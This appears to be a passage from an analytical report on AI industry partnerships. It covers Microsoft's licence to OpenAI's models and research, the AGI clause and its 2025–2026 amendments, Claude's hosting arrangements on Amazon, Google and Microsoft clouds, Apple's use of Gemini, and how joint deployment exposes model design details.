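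TBPN Digest (2025) kept closer to the original wording in saying that Microsoft's research rights "exclude model weights", but a reader who sees only that sentence could easily think Microsoft has no right to the weights at all. The digest also described research IP as "protected" until AGI or 2030, which suggests that Microsoft gains access at that point, but its research rights actually end then.

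The announcement is partly to blame for the confusion. Lockwood's careful notes on the deal called the distinction unclear and asked whether Microsoft retained both kinds of IP on different terms. The answer is yes, since the announcement says Microsoft "retains" the non-research rights.

### Five items under the October 2025 terms

The table applies the wording to five kinds of technology. The last column separates statements in the announcement from inferences a reader has to make.

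| Item | Category | Microsoft's right | How clear is the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a launched model | Model IP, outside research | Through 2032 | Clear |
| Model meant only for internal use | Research IP | Until verified AGI or through 2030 | Clear for the model in general, unclear for its weights |
| Confidential training method | Research IP | Until verified AGI or through 2030 | Clear, except where the method is part of fine-tuning code |
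| Design of a data-centre chip | Data-centre IP, outside research | Microsoft keeps it | Clear that the right exists, but the text gives no end date |
| Consumer device | Consumer hardware | None | Clear for the hardware |

The weights of a model that OpenAI uses only internally are the hardest to classify. The text gives internal models as an example of research IP, but then excludes "model weights" from research IP without limiting the exclusion to launched models.

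"Beyond that" could mean "apart from the internal models just mentioned". Everything about an internal model, including its weights, would then count as research, and Microsoft's rights to it would end early. Or the list could apply to every model, in which case Microsoft would keep its rights to an internal model's weights, probably through 2032, and lose only its rights to the methods early.

The first reading fits the text better. A model consists largely of its architecture and weights, so if research IP excluded both even for internal models, the example would cover almost nothing. But the contract itself may define the terms differently.

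The two readings would make no difference at first, because under both, the October 2025 terms gave Microsoft rights to internal models from the day the terms took effect. Those rights are broader than the access Semafor described in 2024, which did not include OpenAI's most secret research. A contractual right does not show that OpenAI delivers the files, and the two companies have reportedly disagreed about delivery in practice.

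The two readings would lead to different results after the research rights ended. If OpenAI trained a model in 2031 purely to automate its own research, Microsoft would have no claim to it on the first reading. On the second, Microsoft could claim the weights of what might be OpenAI's most capable system, but would have no right to learn how OpenAI had trained it.

A model's intended use can also change. OpenAI might train a model for launch and then hold it back, or start selling one it had built for its own researchers. The published wording classifies models by what they are "intended" for, but it does not specify whose intention counts or as of what date. A model in gated preview is easier to classify because it is no longer purely internal, so Microsoft's rights to it would probably run through 2032.

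OpenAI makes reasoning models partly by training an existing model further with reinforcement learning. If the method is confidential, it would be research IP, but the code that carries it out might count as fine-tuning code, to which Microsoft keeps its rights. That code reveals much of the method, so the early deadline on Microsoft's rights to research IP may protect OpenAI less than it seems to. The list of exceptions doesn't include pretraining code or training data, so OpenAI has a better argument that these count as research.

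In November 2025, soon after the deal, Nadella told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Microsoft had access to OpenAI's work on chips and computer systems, and that consumer hardware was the only OpenAI IP it lacked. This confirms the broader reading of Microsoft's rights to chip IP and fits the published carve-out for data-centre hardware. His summary of the licence leaves out its deadlines, which will matter more in 2030 than they did in 2025.

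The exclusion for consumer hardware covers any device that OpenAI designs for the public, but it does not clearly cover the model that runs on the device. If OpenAI also offered customers that model as a product, Microsoft could argue that its rights to models applied.

### The AGI clause

OpenAI wanted to keep its most powerful technology out of commercial hands, so under the early contracts Microsoft's rights would end once OpenAI reached AGI. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the 2019 contract defines AGI as a "highly autonomous system" that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The wording is almost the same as in OpenAI's 2018 charter.

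The definition was hard to apply because it left unclear how to count economically valuable work, and whether a system had to do the work or only be able to. OpenAI's 2019 announcement described AGI differently, as a system that could master a field to "world-expert level" and master more fields than any one person. A system might meet that description and still be unable to do most jobs.

According to OpenAI's description of its structure, the decision belonged to its non-profit board. The board could therefore end the rights of the company's largest investor by declaring that the technology had crossed a vague threshold. Microsoft would want that declaration to come late, while OpenAI might gain commercially from an early one.

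The 2023 agreement reportedly added a financial test. The Information reported in December 2024, citing documents OpenAI had given to investors, that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, which the documents put at about $100 billion. As reported, the test was whether the systems had the "ability" to earn that much, so OpenAI did not need to have earned it already.

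That threshold may also have risen over time. A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board, which came up at the trial, projected a return of $92 billion on Microsoft's investment. GeekWire reports that a footnote provided for increases of 20% a year from 2025, and four such increases would bring the figure to about $191 billion. If the profit test was tied to the sums owed to investors, the contract's bar for AGI would have risen each year. Neither company has confirmed that the test worked this way.

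The clause was a major sticking point in the 2025 negotiations, according to The Decoder. The October agreement kept OpenAI's power to declare AGI but added an independent expert panel to verify any declaration. The announcement did not name the panel's members, explain how the companies would choose them, or specify the evidence the panel would need.

It also left the definition unclear. In a joint statement of February 27, 2026, published by OpenAI (2026), the companies said that the "contractual definition of AGI" had not changed, but they did not state the definition. The panel might have had to apply the 2019 wording, the profit test, or a newer definition that is still secret.

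Whether OpenAI had reached AGI mattered less after October 2025, because Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models would continue past that point. It still affected exclusivity, the research rights, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, and the limits on Microsoft's own AGI work.

### Microsoft's freedom to build AGI itself

Under the October terms, Microsoft "can now independently pursue AGI", alone or with other companies. The word "now" implies that the earlier contract prevented or at least restricted this. The restriction made commercial sense for OpenAI, because Microsoft could otherwise have used OpenAI's weights and know-how to overtake it.

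The new terms replaced the general restriction with a narrower one. If Microsoft uses OpenAI's IP to develop AGI before anyone has declared AGI, its models are "subject to compute thresholds". The companies did not publish the thresholds, saying only that they were significantly larger than the systems used to train leading models at the time.

It is not even clear what the thresholds measure. One common measure is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, which researchers estimate as

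training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

For the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, trained on 15 trillion tokens, this gives about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. But the phrase "size of the systems" could refer to the number of chips working together. A company that trains for twice as long on the same chips would then perform twice as many operations without using a larger system.

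As published, the restriction applies only to models that use OpenAI's IP. Microsoft could train a model of any size from scratch with its own methods and data, but it would have difficulty showing that the work was independent. Copying OpenAI's code would presumably count as using its IP, and distilling one of its models might too. It is less clear whether drawing on an engineer's memory of an OpenAI experiment would count, and the announcement includes no test for this.

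The restriction also applies only until AGI is "declared", whereas the research rights last until the panel has "verified" AGI. On a literal reading, the thresholds would stop applying as soon as OpenAI declared AGI, even if the panel had not yet reached a decision. Microsoft could then briefly use OpenAI's research without a limit on compute. The drafters may not have meant the two words to have different meanings.

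Microsoft has since used its freedom to move into frontier models. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) links the June 2026 move to the rewritten partnership. There is no public evidence that any of Microsoft's models has come near a threshold.

### What changed in April 2026

In February 2026 the exclusive licence still looked secure. OpenAI had just announced a partnership with Amazon, but the joint statement of February 27 said the October terms still stood. Azure remained the only cloud for "stateless" APIs, in which the server keeps no memory of earlier requests. Requests to an OpenAI model through an Amazon product that used such an API would still run on Azure.

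Two months later, on April 27, Microsoft and OpenAI announced an amendment that ended this arrangement. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's IP "for models and products" through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can serve all its products on any cloud. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell access to OpenAI's models, according to Axios' *OpenAI loosens Microsoft ties as Musk trial begins* (2026).

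In return, OpenAI's products still launch first on Azure, unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support what they need. Microsoft will therefore probably keep the early view of products that Semafor described. Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue. Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft still has OpenAI's promise, dated to 2032, to use $250 billion of Azure services.

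Microsoft's financial reports suggest why it could afford to give up exclusivity. In the year to June 2026, it earned $24.1 billion from its commercial agreements with OpenAI, according to *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温* (陆, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai. In the quarter to September 2026, it earned $10 billion from them, about 11% of its total revenue, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, had predicted in 2019 that if OpenAI succeeded, the real money would come from Azure.

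The amendment also removed most of what was left of the AGI clause. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft had been due to stop once the panel verified AGI. They now continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concluded from this phrase that the clause was dead, and noted that The Verge agreed.

| Term | Effect of AGI under the October 2025 terms | Position after April 2026 |
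|---|---|---|
| Licence to models and products | None; it runs through 2032 | Still runs through 2032 |
| Exclusivity | Ends at AGI | Already over |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | End once the panel verifies AGI | Run through 2030, up to a cap |
| Microsoft's research rights | End once the panel verifies AGI, or after 2030 if that is earlier | Not mentioned |
| Compute thresholds on Microsoft | Apply only before AGI | Not mentioned |

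Willison's conclusion is sound for the licence and the payments, but it goes further than the evidence on research rights and compute thresholds, which the announcement doesn't mention. The companies may have dropped the panel altogether or kept it for these two purposes.

The partnership revision reported in July 2026 was almost certainly the April amendment. Malik (2026), in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*, wrote on July 28 that the companies had revised their partnership "again", but every term in the article matches the April announcement: a non-exclusive licence through 2032, freedom to use other clouds, launches first on Azure, no more payments from Microsoft to OpenAI, and capped payments from OpenAI to Microsoft through 2030. The Yicai article, published ten days later, also dates the latest update to April.

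Malik's version differs slightly from the announcement. It allows OpenAI to launch a product elsewhere if Microsoft "cannot or chooses not to" support it, where the announcement has "cannot and chooses not to". Malik's wording would let Microsoft waive its priority at will, while the announcement's would also require Microsoft to be unable to support the product. This looks like a loose paraphrase and is not evidence of a new term.

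### Did the research rights survive?

No public source settles whether Microsoft still has rights to OpenAI's research. The April announcement neither confirms nor ends them.

The omission of research from the April wording is only weak evidence that Microsoft lost its research rights. In February 2026 the companies described Microsoft's licence as covering IP "across OpenAI models and products", also without mentioning research. The same statement confirmed that the October terms had not changed, so the research rights must still have existed and "models and products" was evidently shorthand. An amendment normally leaves in force whatever it does not change, and the April wording closely follows the October clause on models and products, which was always separate from the one on research.

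There is some evidence on the other side. The companies said they wanted to "simplify" the partnership, and a separate research licence with its own expiry date is the kind of provision they might have removed. If they abolished the expert panel, they would also have had to rewrite the research clause, since one of its two end dates depended on the panel.

The rights probably survived, possibly with 2030 as a fixed end date. Nadella testified in May 2026 that Microsoft had broad access to OpenAI's technology, which is consistent with the rights surviving but also with a licence to models and products alone.

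## What do other commercial partners get?

Microsoft and OpenAI have published a summary of their licence. Other labs and their partners have mostly disclosed how much money and computing power is involved, but not the terms on technology. The public evidence on those terms comes from press releases, the contracts that ordinary customers sign, and a few leaks. It is enough to partly answer four questions about each deal: who runs the model, who holds the weights, who may inspect or change them, and whether the partner gets anything unreleased.

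Claude is the easiest model to compare across partners because Anthropic sells it through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In April 2026, Anthropic described it as the only frontier model on all three of the largest clouds. The company that runs Claude for the customer varies by cloud, and even between two products on the same cloud.

### Amazon and Anthropic

In September 2023 Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic for a minority stake. In a joint announcement, the companies promised customers of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, access to future generations of Claude through Bedrock, the AWS service that offers models from several labs. AWS customers would also get "early access to unique features for model customization and fine-tuning capabilities".

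This promise was to AWS's customers and covered tools for adapting Anthropic's models, not the models themselves, so it did not mean that Amazon would see the models early. LexisNexis, a legal publisher, was already working with both companies to put its own fine-tuned version of Claude 2 on Bedrock. AWS planned to offer this fine-tuning as a self-service feature, which would not give customers the weights.

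Two other parts of the 2023 deal gave Amazon a closer view of Anthropic's work. Anthropic chose AWS as its main cloud provider for safety research and for developing future models, and it agreed to help design Amazon's AI chips. Anthropic would therefore work on unreleased models in Amazon's data centres.

Amazon and Anthropic expanded their deal in April 2026. Amazon invested another $5 billion and may add up to $20 billion more if commercial milestones are met. Including the $8 billion it had invested earlier, its total could reach $33 billion. Anthropic committed more than $100 billion over ten years to AWS technology and secured up to 5 gigawatts of computing capacity. It was already using over a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips to train and serve Claude.

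Neither company mentions an Amazon licence to Claude's weights, code or research in its statement. This is only weak evidence that no such licence exists, because both statements were written for investors and customers. AWS must have some permission to run Claude, or it could not offer the model on Bedrock.

Anthropic also gives Amazon's chip designers at Annapurna Labs "direct feedback from Claude training workloads", and Amazon says the two teams communicate almost daily. They discuss everything from low-level optimisation to the architecture of the next chips. Anthropic uses Project Rainier, a cluster of nearly half a million Trainium2 chips, to build future versions of Claude.

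Amazon therefore hosts unreleased models, and some of its engineers hear how the training runs perform. To make a chip faster for a particular job, engineers generally need to know the matrix sizes, the number formats and how much data passes between chips. Amazon's chip designers could learn these details without seeing the weights, and they have probably learned some of them for unreleased models, though neither company has said what information they share.

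### Two ways to buy Claude from Amazon

An AWS customer can use Claude through Bedrock or through the newer Claude Platform on AWS. The models are largely the same, but a different company operates each service.

In its terms for Bedrock customers, Anthropic (2024) describes the service as "hosted and managed" by AWS. Anthropic supplies AWS with technology that gives customers access to Claude, but this does not let Anthropic see their prompts or Claude's answers. Anthropic receives only usage data, such as how much a customer uses the service and whether anyone has submitted harmful content. AWS likewise tells customers in its guidance that it processes their prompts and Claude's answers and does not share them with Anthropic.

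If Anthropic cannot see the requests, AWS must be running Claude on machines that AWS controls, and the weights must be on those machines in some form. The customer terms do not settle whether any AWS employee could read the weights. That depends on how Bedrock isolates the models.

The terms are much clearer about the customer. A Bedrock customer may not reverse-engineer or duplicate the service, use it to build a competing product, or train a competing model on it without Anthropic's express approval. The customer owns the answers but gets no other rights to Anthropic's technology. Anthropic doesn't run the service, but it can require AWS to suspend a customer who breaks these rules.

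Amazon's engineers have access to Claude for building products, and Amazon also develops its own family of models, called Nova. An ordinary customer may not use Claude's answers to train a rival model without permission. Amazon has its own contract with Anthropic, which is secret, so the public does not know whether the same restriction applies to Amazon's model developers.

Anthropic runs the Claude Platform on AWS, which became generally available on May 11 (AWS, 2026). Customers sign in with their AWS accounts and pay through their AWS bills, but Anthropic processes their data outside AWS's security boundary. Anthropic says it also serves these customers from a separate pool of computing capacity and sets their usage limits. AWS sets the usage limits for Bedrock.

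The companies do not say which buildings lie outside the AWS boundary. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' legal terms, reports that Anthropic lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft as infrastructure suppliers for all its products worldwide. The boundary marks who controls the service, so a request through the Claude Platform could still run on a machine that Anthropic rents from Amazon.

Claude Platform customers get new models as they launch and, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS*, new features on the day they are released. They can also try beta features, but these are unfinished products that Anthropic has chosen to show customers, and they reveal little about its unreleased research.

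The 2024 Bedrock terms include a similar provision for services in "pre-release, beta, or trial form". Anthropic could therefore offer a gated preview on Bedrock, and AWS would then be running a model before its general launch. Preview customers would see only the model's outputs.

### Claude on Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry

Google sells Claude through Vertex AI, its cloud service for AI models, and describes Claude there as a fully managed service. Google therefore runs the machines, much as AWS does for Bedrock. Google also supplies Anthropic with its own AI chips, called TPUs, and in October 2025 Anthropic announced plans to use up to a million of them.

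Google's position is more delicate than Amazon's because its Gemini models compete directly with Claude at the frontier. Its shares give it little formal control over Anthropic. The New York Times reported in March 2025, based on court filings, that Google had no voting rights, no board seats and no right to send an observer to board meetings. But these limits do not determine what Google's cloud engineers can see. No public document shows whether they can read Claude's weights, or what stops them from passing information to the Gemini team.

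Microsoft was at first less involved in running Claude. According to an answer on Microsoft's support forum, Anthropic originally ran the models offered in Foundry on its own infrastructure, while Microsoft handled identity checks, billing and API management. Microsoft was therefore a reseller, and its machines did not need to hold the weights.

By July 2026, Claude was generally available in Foundry on Microsoft's own cloud. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*, Azure hosts the models, but Anthropic operates the inference and processes the data. On Bedrock, AWS does all three. Claude's weights must now be on Azure machines while customers are using Claude, even though Microsoft does not operate the model.

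Verdict, a technology news site, reports that customers can still choose the older "hosted on Anthropic" option if they want features or versions of Claude that the Azure service doesn't yet have. Anthropic and Microsoft intend to make the two options match. Until they do, Microsoft's machines may lack some versions of Claude that Microsoft's customers can buy.

Whoever runs a model can normally see what customers type into it, so a lab that keeps control of its model tends to receive its customers' data. Some customers cannot accept this. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic's safety systems can flag content for its staff to review, and this content may leave Azure even when Azure hosts the model. Foundry also had no European data zone to keep Claude's processing within Europe. One consultant wrote on Reddit that a large Dutch bank had forbidden using Claude through Foundry for this reason.

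On Bedrock, by contrast, the customer's prompts stay with AWS, but Anthropic lets AWS, which also builds models, operate its model. The Foundry arrangement looks safer for a lab's weights, provided that a lab that operates the inference itself can prevent the owner of the machines from reading their memory. Neither company has published enough detail to check this.

### Apple and Google

Apple and Google confirmed their partnership on January 12, 2026, in a joint statement that described Google's technology as "the most capable foundation for Apple Foundation Models", the models behind Apple's AI features. The companies did not disclose the terms. Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri* (2026) cites an earlier Bloomberg report that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year.

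"Foundation" could mean at least three things here. Apple could run Gemini as it is, fine-tune Gemini's weights into its own model, or use Gemini to train separate models. Apple would need a copy of the weights to do either of the first two on its own machines, but it could do the third with only Gemini's answers.

In March 2026, The Information reported, citing a single source, that Apple can make smaller models from Gemini, some of which would fit on a phone. It said Apple had "complete access to the Gemini model in its own data center facilities". The outlet had already reported that Apple could fine-tune Gemini to answer the way Apple wanted.

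9to5Mac's *New details on Apple-Google AI deal revealed, including Gemini changes* relays a report that Apple has "complete access" to Gemini and that Apple's smaller models can learn to imitate Gemini's internal computations. "Complete access" alone could mean only that Apple may run the model as much as it likes, but imitating the computations would require a view of Gemini's internal activity, which a sealed copy would not give. If the account is correct, Apple can see more of Gemini's internals than any of the public documents show Amazon, Google or Microsoft can see of Claude's.

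Access to the weights does not guarantee a good result. The person who described the deal said distillation could be tricky because Apple's goals for Siri do not always match Gemini's strengths. Apple's own model team was still working, though 9to5Mac described its aims as very unclear.

The Financial Times reported in January 2026 that the deal was a cloud computing contract that could bring Google several billion dollars over time. Cloud customers usually rent the use of a model and never receive its weights. But a cloud contract can cover almost anything, including a copy of a model, so this report doesn't contradict the one from March.

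Apple presented its new assistant, Siri AI, at its developer conference on June 8, 2026. Apple confirmed in its keynote that the assistant used both Gemini and Apple's own models, according to Nachez's article *Siri AI* in the French trade publication ActuIA. Citing technical details from the news site AppleInsider, Nachez concluded that Gemini served as a teacher when Apple trained its own models and also answered requests in the cloud when they were too demanding for a phone.

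According to the same details, Apple's own models contain no Gemini code when they run. That would be true if Apple had distilled Gemini, but also if it had adapted a copy of Gemini's weights and ran them with its own software, because weights are not code.

Nachez also relayed a report by The Information that some cloud requests would run on Nvidia chips in Google's data centres. Apple has not confirmed this. It would be a change for Apple, which built its Private Cloud Compute servers around its own chips to control the whole process.

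The reports are compatible if Apple uses Gemini in more than one place. Apple could use a copy in its own data centres to make smaller models, run those models on phones and its own servers, and send the hardest requests to Google. Apple would then have deep access to one copy of Gemini and be an ordinary cloud customer for another. This is a reconstruction from separate reports, and the actual arrangement may be simpler.

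Nachez argues that Apple's dependence on Google for training is temporary, because Apple can choose another teacher model for its next models, while dependence on Google's servers affects the privacy, speed and cost of every request. This is true of the technology, but the contract may also limit what Apple can do with the models it has already distilled. If Apple had to withdraw them when the deal ended, training would create a lasting dependence too.

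Apple has confirmed that it uses Gemini. Neither Apple nor Google has publicly confirmed what Apple pays, whether it has the weights, whether it is allowed to inspect Gemini's internal activity, or what part Google plays in running Siri. It is also unknown whether Apple receives new versions of Gemini before they launch. Apple would have good reason to want them early, because it plans its phone software a year ahead.

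### Amazon and OpenAI

On February 27, 2026, Amazon and OpenAI announced a partnership that included more than Amazon's planned $50 billion investment. OpenAI agreed to use about 2 gigawatts of computing capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips. The two companies would build a service on Bedrock for AI agents that retain context from their earlier work, and AWS would be the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing such agents.

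They also agreed to develop customised OpenAI models for Amazon's consumer products. Amazon's teams would be able to adapt these models and would use them alongside Nova.

A customised model could be a launched OpenAI model with extra training, in which case Amazon would learn little more than any other fine-tuning customer. OpenAI could also build a model for Amazon alone and never launch it. Amazon would then have a model that nobody else could buy, but it would not necessarily see OpenAI's research. The announcement does not specify who holds the weights of these models or who owns the changes that Amazon's teams make.

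When the companies signed the deal, Microsoft still had exclusive rights that limited what OpenAI could run on Amazon's cloud, and the two partners disagreed about what those rights covered. The April amendment allows Amazon to host OpenAI's models, but it doesn't show that Amazon may inspect them.

### Microsoft as the owner of the weights

Microsoft licenses its in-house MAI models to customers through MAI Licensed Weights, an Azure-only programme it introduced in November 2026. *MAI Licensed Weights, los modelos de Microsoft en tu Azure* (Maldonado, 2026) reports that an adapted model runs in the customer's own Azure account and that Microsoft does not publish the weights. AT&T, an early user, cut its costs by a factor of 50.

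How much control customers have depends on how they adapt the model. If they run their own training code on the weights, they can normally read them, and only the contract and Azure's security stop them from taking a copy. If they upload data to a tool that Microsoft runs, they may never see the weights, and "licensed" would mean little more than it does for ordinary fine-tuning. It is also unclear whether customers may keep an adapted model after the licence ends, given that they have nowhere outside Azure to run it.

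Microsoft was less strict about location in June 2026, when it launched an earlier group of MAI models. Microsoft AI's *Building a hill-climbing machine* said that developers would be able to tune the weights themselves for the first time. Microsoft also planned to offer the models through Fireworks and Baseten, two companies that run AI models for other businesses. If these companies run the MAI models on their own systems, they hold the weights outside Microsoft's direct control.

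In the same post, Microsoft described a medical model it was developing with Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group. Mayo Clinic will own the model and run it first in its own environment, and other organisations will later get it through Foundry. Microsoft gives up far more than in the licensing programme, probably because the model depends on Mayo Clinic's clinical knowledge and patient data.

Microsoft AI also said that it built every component of its models itself and did not distil them from other labs' models. This matters because Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's technology. No outsider has published a check of the claim. Even if it is accurate, Microsoft's researchers may still have learned something useful from years of working with OpenAI.

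### Licences that came with staff

In three other deals, a large company licensed a smaller one's technology and hired its leaders at the same time. Each licence covered what the smaller company had already built, and the leaders brought knowledge of how they had built it.

Microsoft made such a deal with Inflection AI, the developer of the chatbot Pi, in March 2024. It hired most of the staff and two of the founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and put Suleyman in charge of its consumer AI. Microsoft agreed to pay about $650 million, according to a person who spoke to Reuters. Press accounts at the time said most of the money was for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's models, and about $30 million was for Inflection's agreement not to sue over the hiring.

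The smaller payment suggests why a licence is useful even to a buyer with little interest in the models. Researchers who change jobs must normally keep their old employer's secrets. If the new employer has licensed the technology, the old employer will find it much harder to object when they use what they know. This is an inference about the Inflection licence's purpose, because the licence is secret.

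In August 2024, Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, gave Google a non-exclusive licence to its existing language-model technology. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, returned to Google with some of the research team. The Wall Street Journal reported that Google paid about $2.7 billion. Shazeer had helped invent the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, and soon became one of Gemini's technical leaders. Google could already train larger models than Character.AI's, so the researchers were probably worth more to it than the weights.

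In July 2025 Google paid about $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive licence to some of the technology of Windsurf, a maker of AI coding tools, and hired its chief executive, Varun Mohan, and leading members of its research team. Google took no stake in the company. Days later another coding company, Cognition, agreed to buy the rest of Windsurf, including its product and intellectual property.

OpenAI had earlier tried to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that the plan had caused a dispute with Microsoft, because Microsoft's licence gave it access to OpenAI's intellectual property and OpenAI did not want that to include Windsurf's. Microsoft sells a rival coding assistant, GitHub Copilot. A licence as broad as Microsoft's can therefore extend to technology that a lab acquires later, and may make the lab a less attractive buyer.

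A licence-and-hire deal can give the buyer more know-how than any of the cloud partnerships, but the buyer gets no access to the smaller company's later work unless the licence covers it. Microsoft's licence from OpenAI is more valuable in this respect because it covers models OpenAI has not yet built.

### The deals compared

In the table, "published" means a company has stated the fact or it follows directly from the company's terms, and "reported" means the press reported it. A company that hosts a model counts as holding the weights even if it cannot read them.

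| Deal | Who runs the model? | Who holds the weights? | Who may inspect or change them? | Is anything unreleased included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | AWS (published) | AWS (published) | AWS's rights unknown; Anthropic may offer customers fine-tuning (published) | Pre-release services possible (published) |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic (published) | Unknown | Unknown | Beta features (published) |
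| Amazon's hosting of Claude's training | Anthropic, on Amazon's chips (published) | Amazon, as host (published) | Unknown | Future models train there (published); Amazon's access to them unknown |
| Claude on Google's Vertex AI | Google (published) | Google (published) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Claude in Foundry, hosted on Azure | Anthropic (published) | Microsoft, as host (published) | Unknown | Unknown |
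| Gemini for Apple | Apple, with Google for some requests (reported) | Apple and Google (reported) | Apple may fine-tune, distil and study internal activity (reported) | Unknown |
| Customised OpenAI models for Amazon | Unknown | Unknown | Amazon's teams may adapt the models (published); inspection unknown | Models made for Amazon (published); research unknown |
| MAI Licensed Weights | The customer, in Azure (reported) | Microsoft, as host (reported) | Customers may adapt them (reported); inspection unknown | Unknown |
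| Inflection, Character.AI and Windsurf | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Know-how moved with the staff (inference); later models unknown |

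## Why is the line hard to hold once partners deploy together?

In June 2024 Semafor reported that Mustafa Suleyman, who had been running Microsoft's consumer AI unit for about three months, was studying the secret algorithms behind GPT-4 and other OpenAI models. Microsoft's licence entitled him to do so, but some OpenAI employees disliked it. Suleyman had earlier co-founded DeepMind, the lab that OpenAI's founders had set out to counter.

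Unnamed people, some of them at the two companies, described the rule that Microsoft could see launched products but not secret research. The article gave no separate source for its remark that Microsoft often saw products long before the public did. Microsoft, OpenAI and Suleyman declined to comment. The remark is still easy to believe because Microsoft had already done this openly with GPT-4.

### Preparing a model for millions of users

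On February 7, 2023, Microsoft launched a new version of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot. It said the chatbot ran on a next-generation OpenAI model but did not name it. OpenAI announced GPT-4 on March 14, and Microsoft confirmed the same day that people using the new Bing had been talking to an early version of GPT-4 for five weeks. Microsoft had reportedly tried the model on users in India before that.

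During those five weeks, GPT-4 was part of a launched Microsoft product but still an unannounced OpenAI model, so it is unclear whether a rule that covers "launched products" would cover it. The rule fits the months of preparation before February even less well.

Engineers can't prepare a large service without knowing a good deal about the model's design. Microsoft has published enough about one of its own models to show why, in Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the technical paper for its first reasoning model. As a model writes, it stores intermediate results for the earlier tokens so that it does not have to compute them again. In MAI-Thinking-1, 65 of the 78 layers look back over only the last 512 tokens. The other 13 look back over the whole conversation, and each of them stores 2,048 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, the long-range layers need

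13 × 2,048 × 2 bytes ≈ 53 kilobytes per token.

A conversation of the maximum length, about 262,000 tokens, takes up about 14 gigabytes of memory. If all 78 layers attended to the whole conversation, it would take up about 84 gigabytes. A chip with 192 gigabytes of memory, if it held nothing else, could fit 13 such conversations with the first design and 2 with the second, so anyone ordering chips for a launch has to know which design the lab has chosen.

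Microsoft's engineers narrowed one part of MAI-Thinking-1 from 3,328 numbers to 3,072 because the software that passes data between chips required a multiple of 512. If two companies had shared this work, the one running the chips would have had to tell the other about the limit, and would have learned the model's dimensions in return.

The public doesn't know how Microsoft and OpenAI divided the work on Bing. A lab can do more of the deployment work itself. Anthropic, for example, operates Claude on Microsoft's machines, so Microsoft's engineers may need to know less about Claude than they did about GPT-4.

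### Hardware for models that do not exist yet

A new AI chip takes years to design and manufacture, and a large data centre takes almost as long to build, so the supplier has to ask what the lab's models will look like before the lab has trained them. Semafor reported that some Microsoft engineers came to know OpenAI's algorithms this way.

A poor match between a model and its hardware wastes a lot of computing power. Microsoft AI measured how much of its chips' peak arithmetic speed it used while training successive versions of its model. One new version had 512 "experts", the specialised sub-networks that each handle some of the tokens, up from 192 in the previous version, and it ran on 8,192 chips instead of 4,096. Usage fell from 22% to about 16%, and the engineers had to rewrite parts of their software to bring it back to 20%. Before the rewrite, the cluster did about a fifth less work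 than it did afterwards.

In that case, Microsoft had an incentive to pass design information between its own teams. A lab and its chip supplier have the same incentive, but the supplier may also be a rival. Microsoft now designs chips to suit its own models, as Suleyman told Semafor in 2026, and it also builds data centres for OpenAI. A contract limited to launched products would be of little use to the people planning those data centres.

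### What engineers remember

Suleyman's job at Microsoft combined two roles that a cautious lab would want to keep apart. His group built consumer products on OpenAI's software, according to *Microsoft-OpenAI ties shows signs of fraying due to concerns over stability* (Metz, Isaac and Griffith, 2024), a New York Times report based on interviews with 19 people. Two people familiar with Microsoft's plans said that he also led its effort to replace OpenAI's services. Anything he learned about OpenAI's algorithms while building those products could also inform his work on replacing them.

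The Semafor article suggested that OpenAI was not too worried, because the field moved so fast that anything Microsoft saw would soon be obsolete. Much of the detail does become obsolete quickly, but some lessons last longer, and they can be short enough to pass on in conversation.

In its own research, for example, Microsoft AI had to choose between two mixtures of training data, one with extra science text and one that was about half code. The science-heavy mixture did better on science questions in small tests. But when the team trained two larger models on about 20 trillion tokens each, the code-heavy mixture overtook it partway through. The researchers suspected that two repetitive sources had helped the small models but had too little variety for the large ones.

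By the usual estimate, each of the larger runs took about 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Together they used nearly as much computation as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. The main lesson, that a small test can pick the wrong data for a large model, fits in one sentence. Microsoft published it, but labs keep many such findings secret. An engineer who has heard one can use it years later without copying anything.

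### Degrees of release

Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not put it on general sale. The model was unusually good at finding software flaws, so Anthropic gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing to let them repair their systems first. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell Claude, were among the first participants. The programme later grew to include power, water and hospital operators in more than 15 countries, according to a related headline in ComplexDiscovery's *Microsoft’s first reasoning model arrives with a provenance pitch*.

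Mythos Preview is hardly secret research, since hospitals in several countries are using it, but ordinary customers could not buy it. A contract that gives a partner "released" models could therefore include or exclude it, depending on how the contract defines the word. Anthropic avoided the problem by choosing which companies to invite. Such a preview normally gives participants only the model's outputs, so Google and Microsoft could test a rival's best model without necessarily learning how it worked.

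A company can launch a model publicly before most customers can use it. Microsoft presented MAI-Thinking-1 on stage on June 2, 2026, but the *MAI-thinking-1 model card*, Microsoft AI's short description of the model for customers, listed it as a private preview that required an access request.

### The dispute over o1

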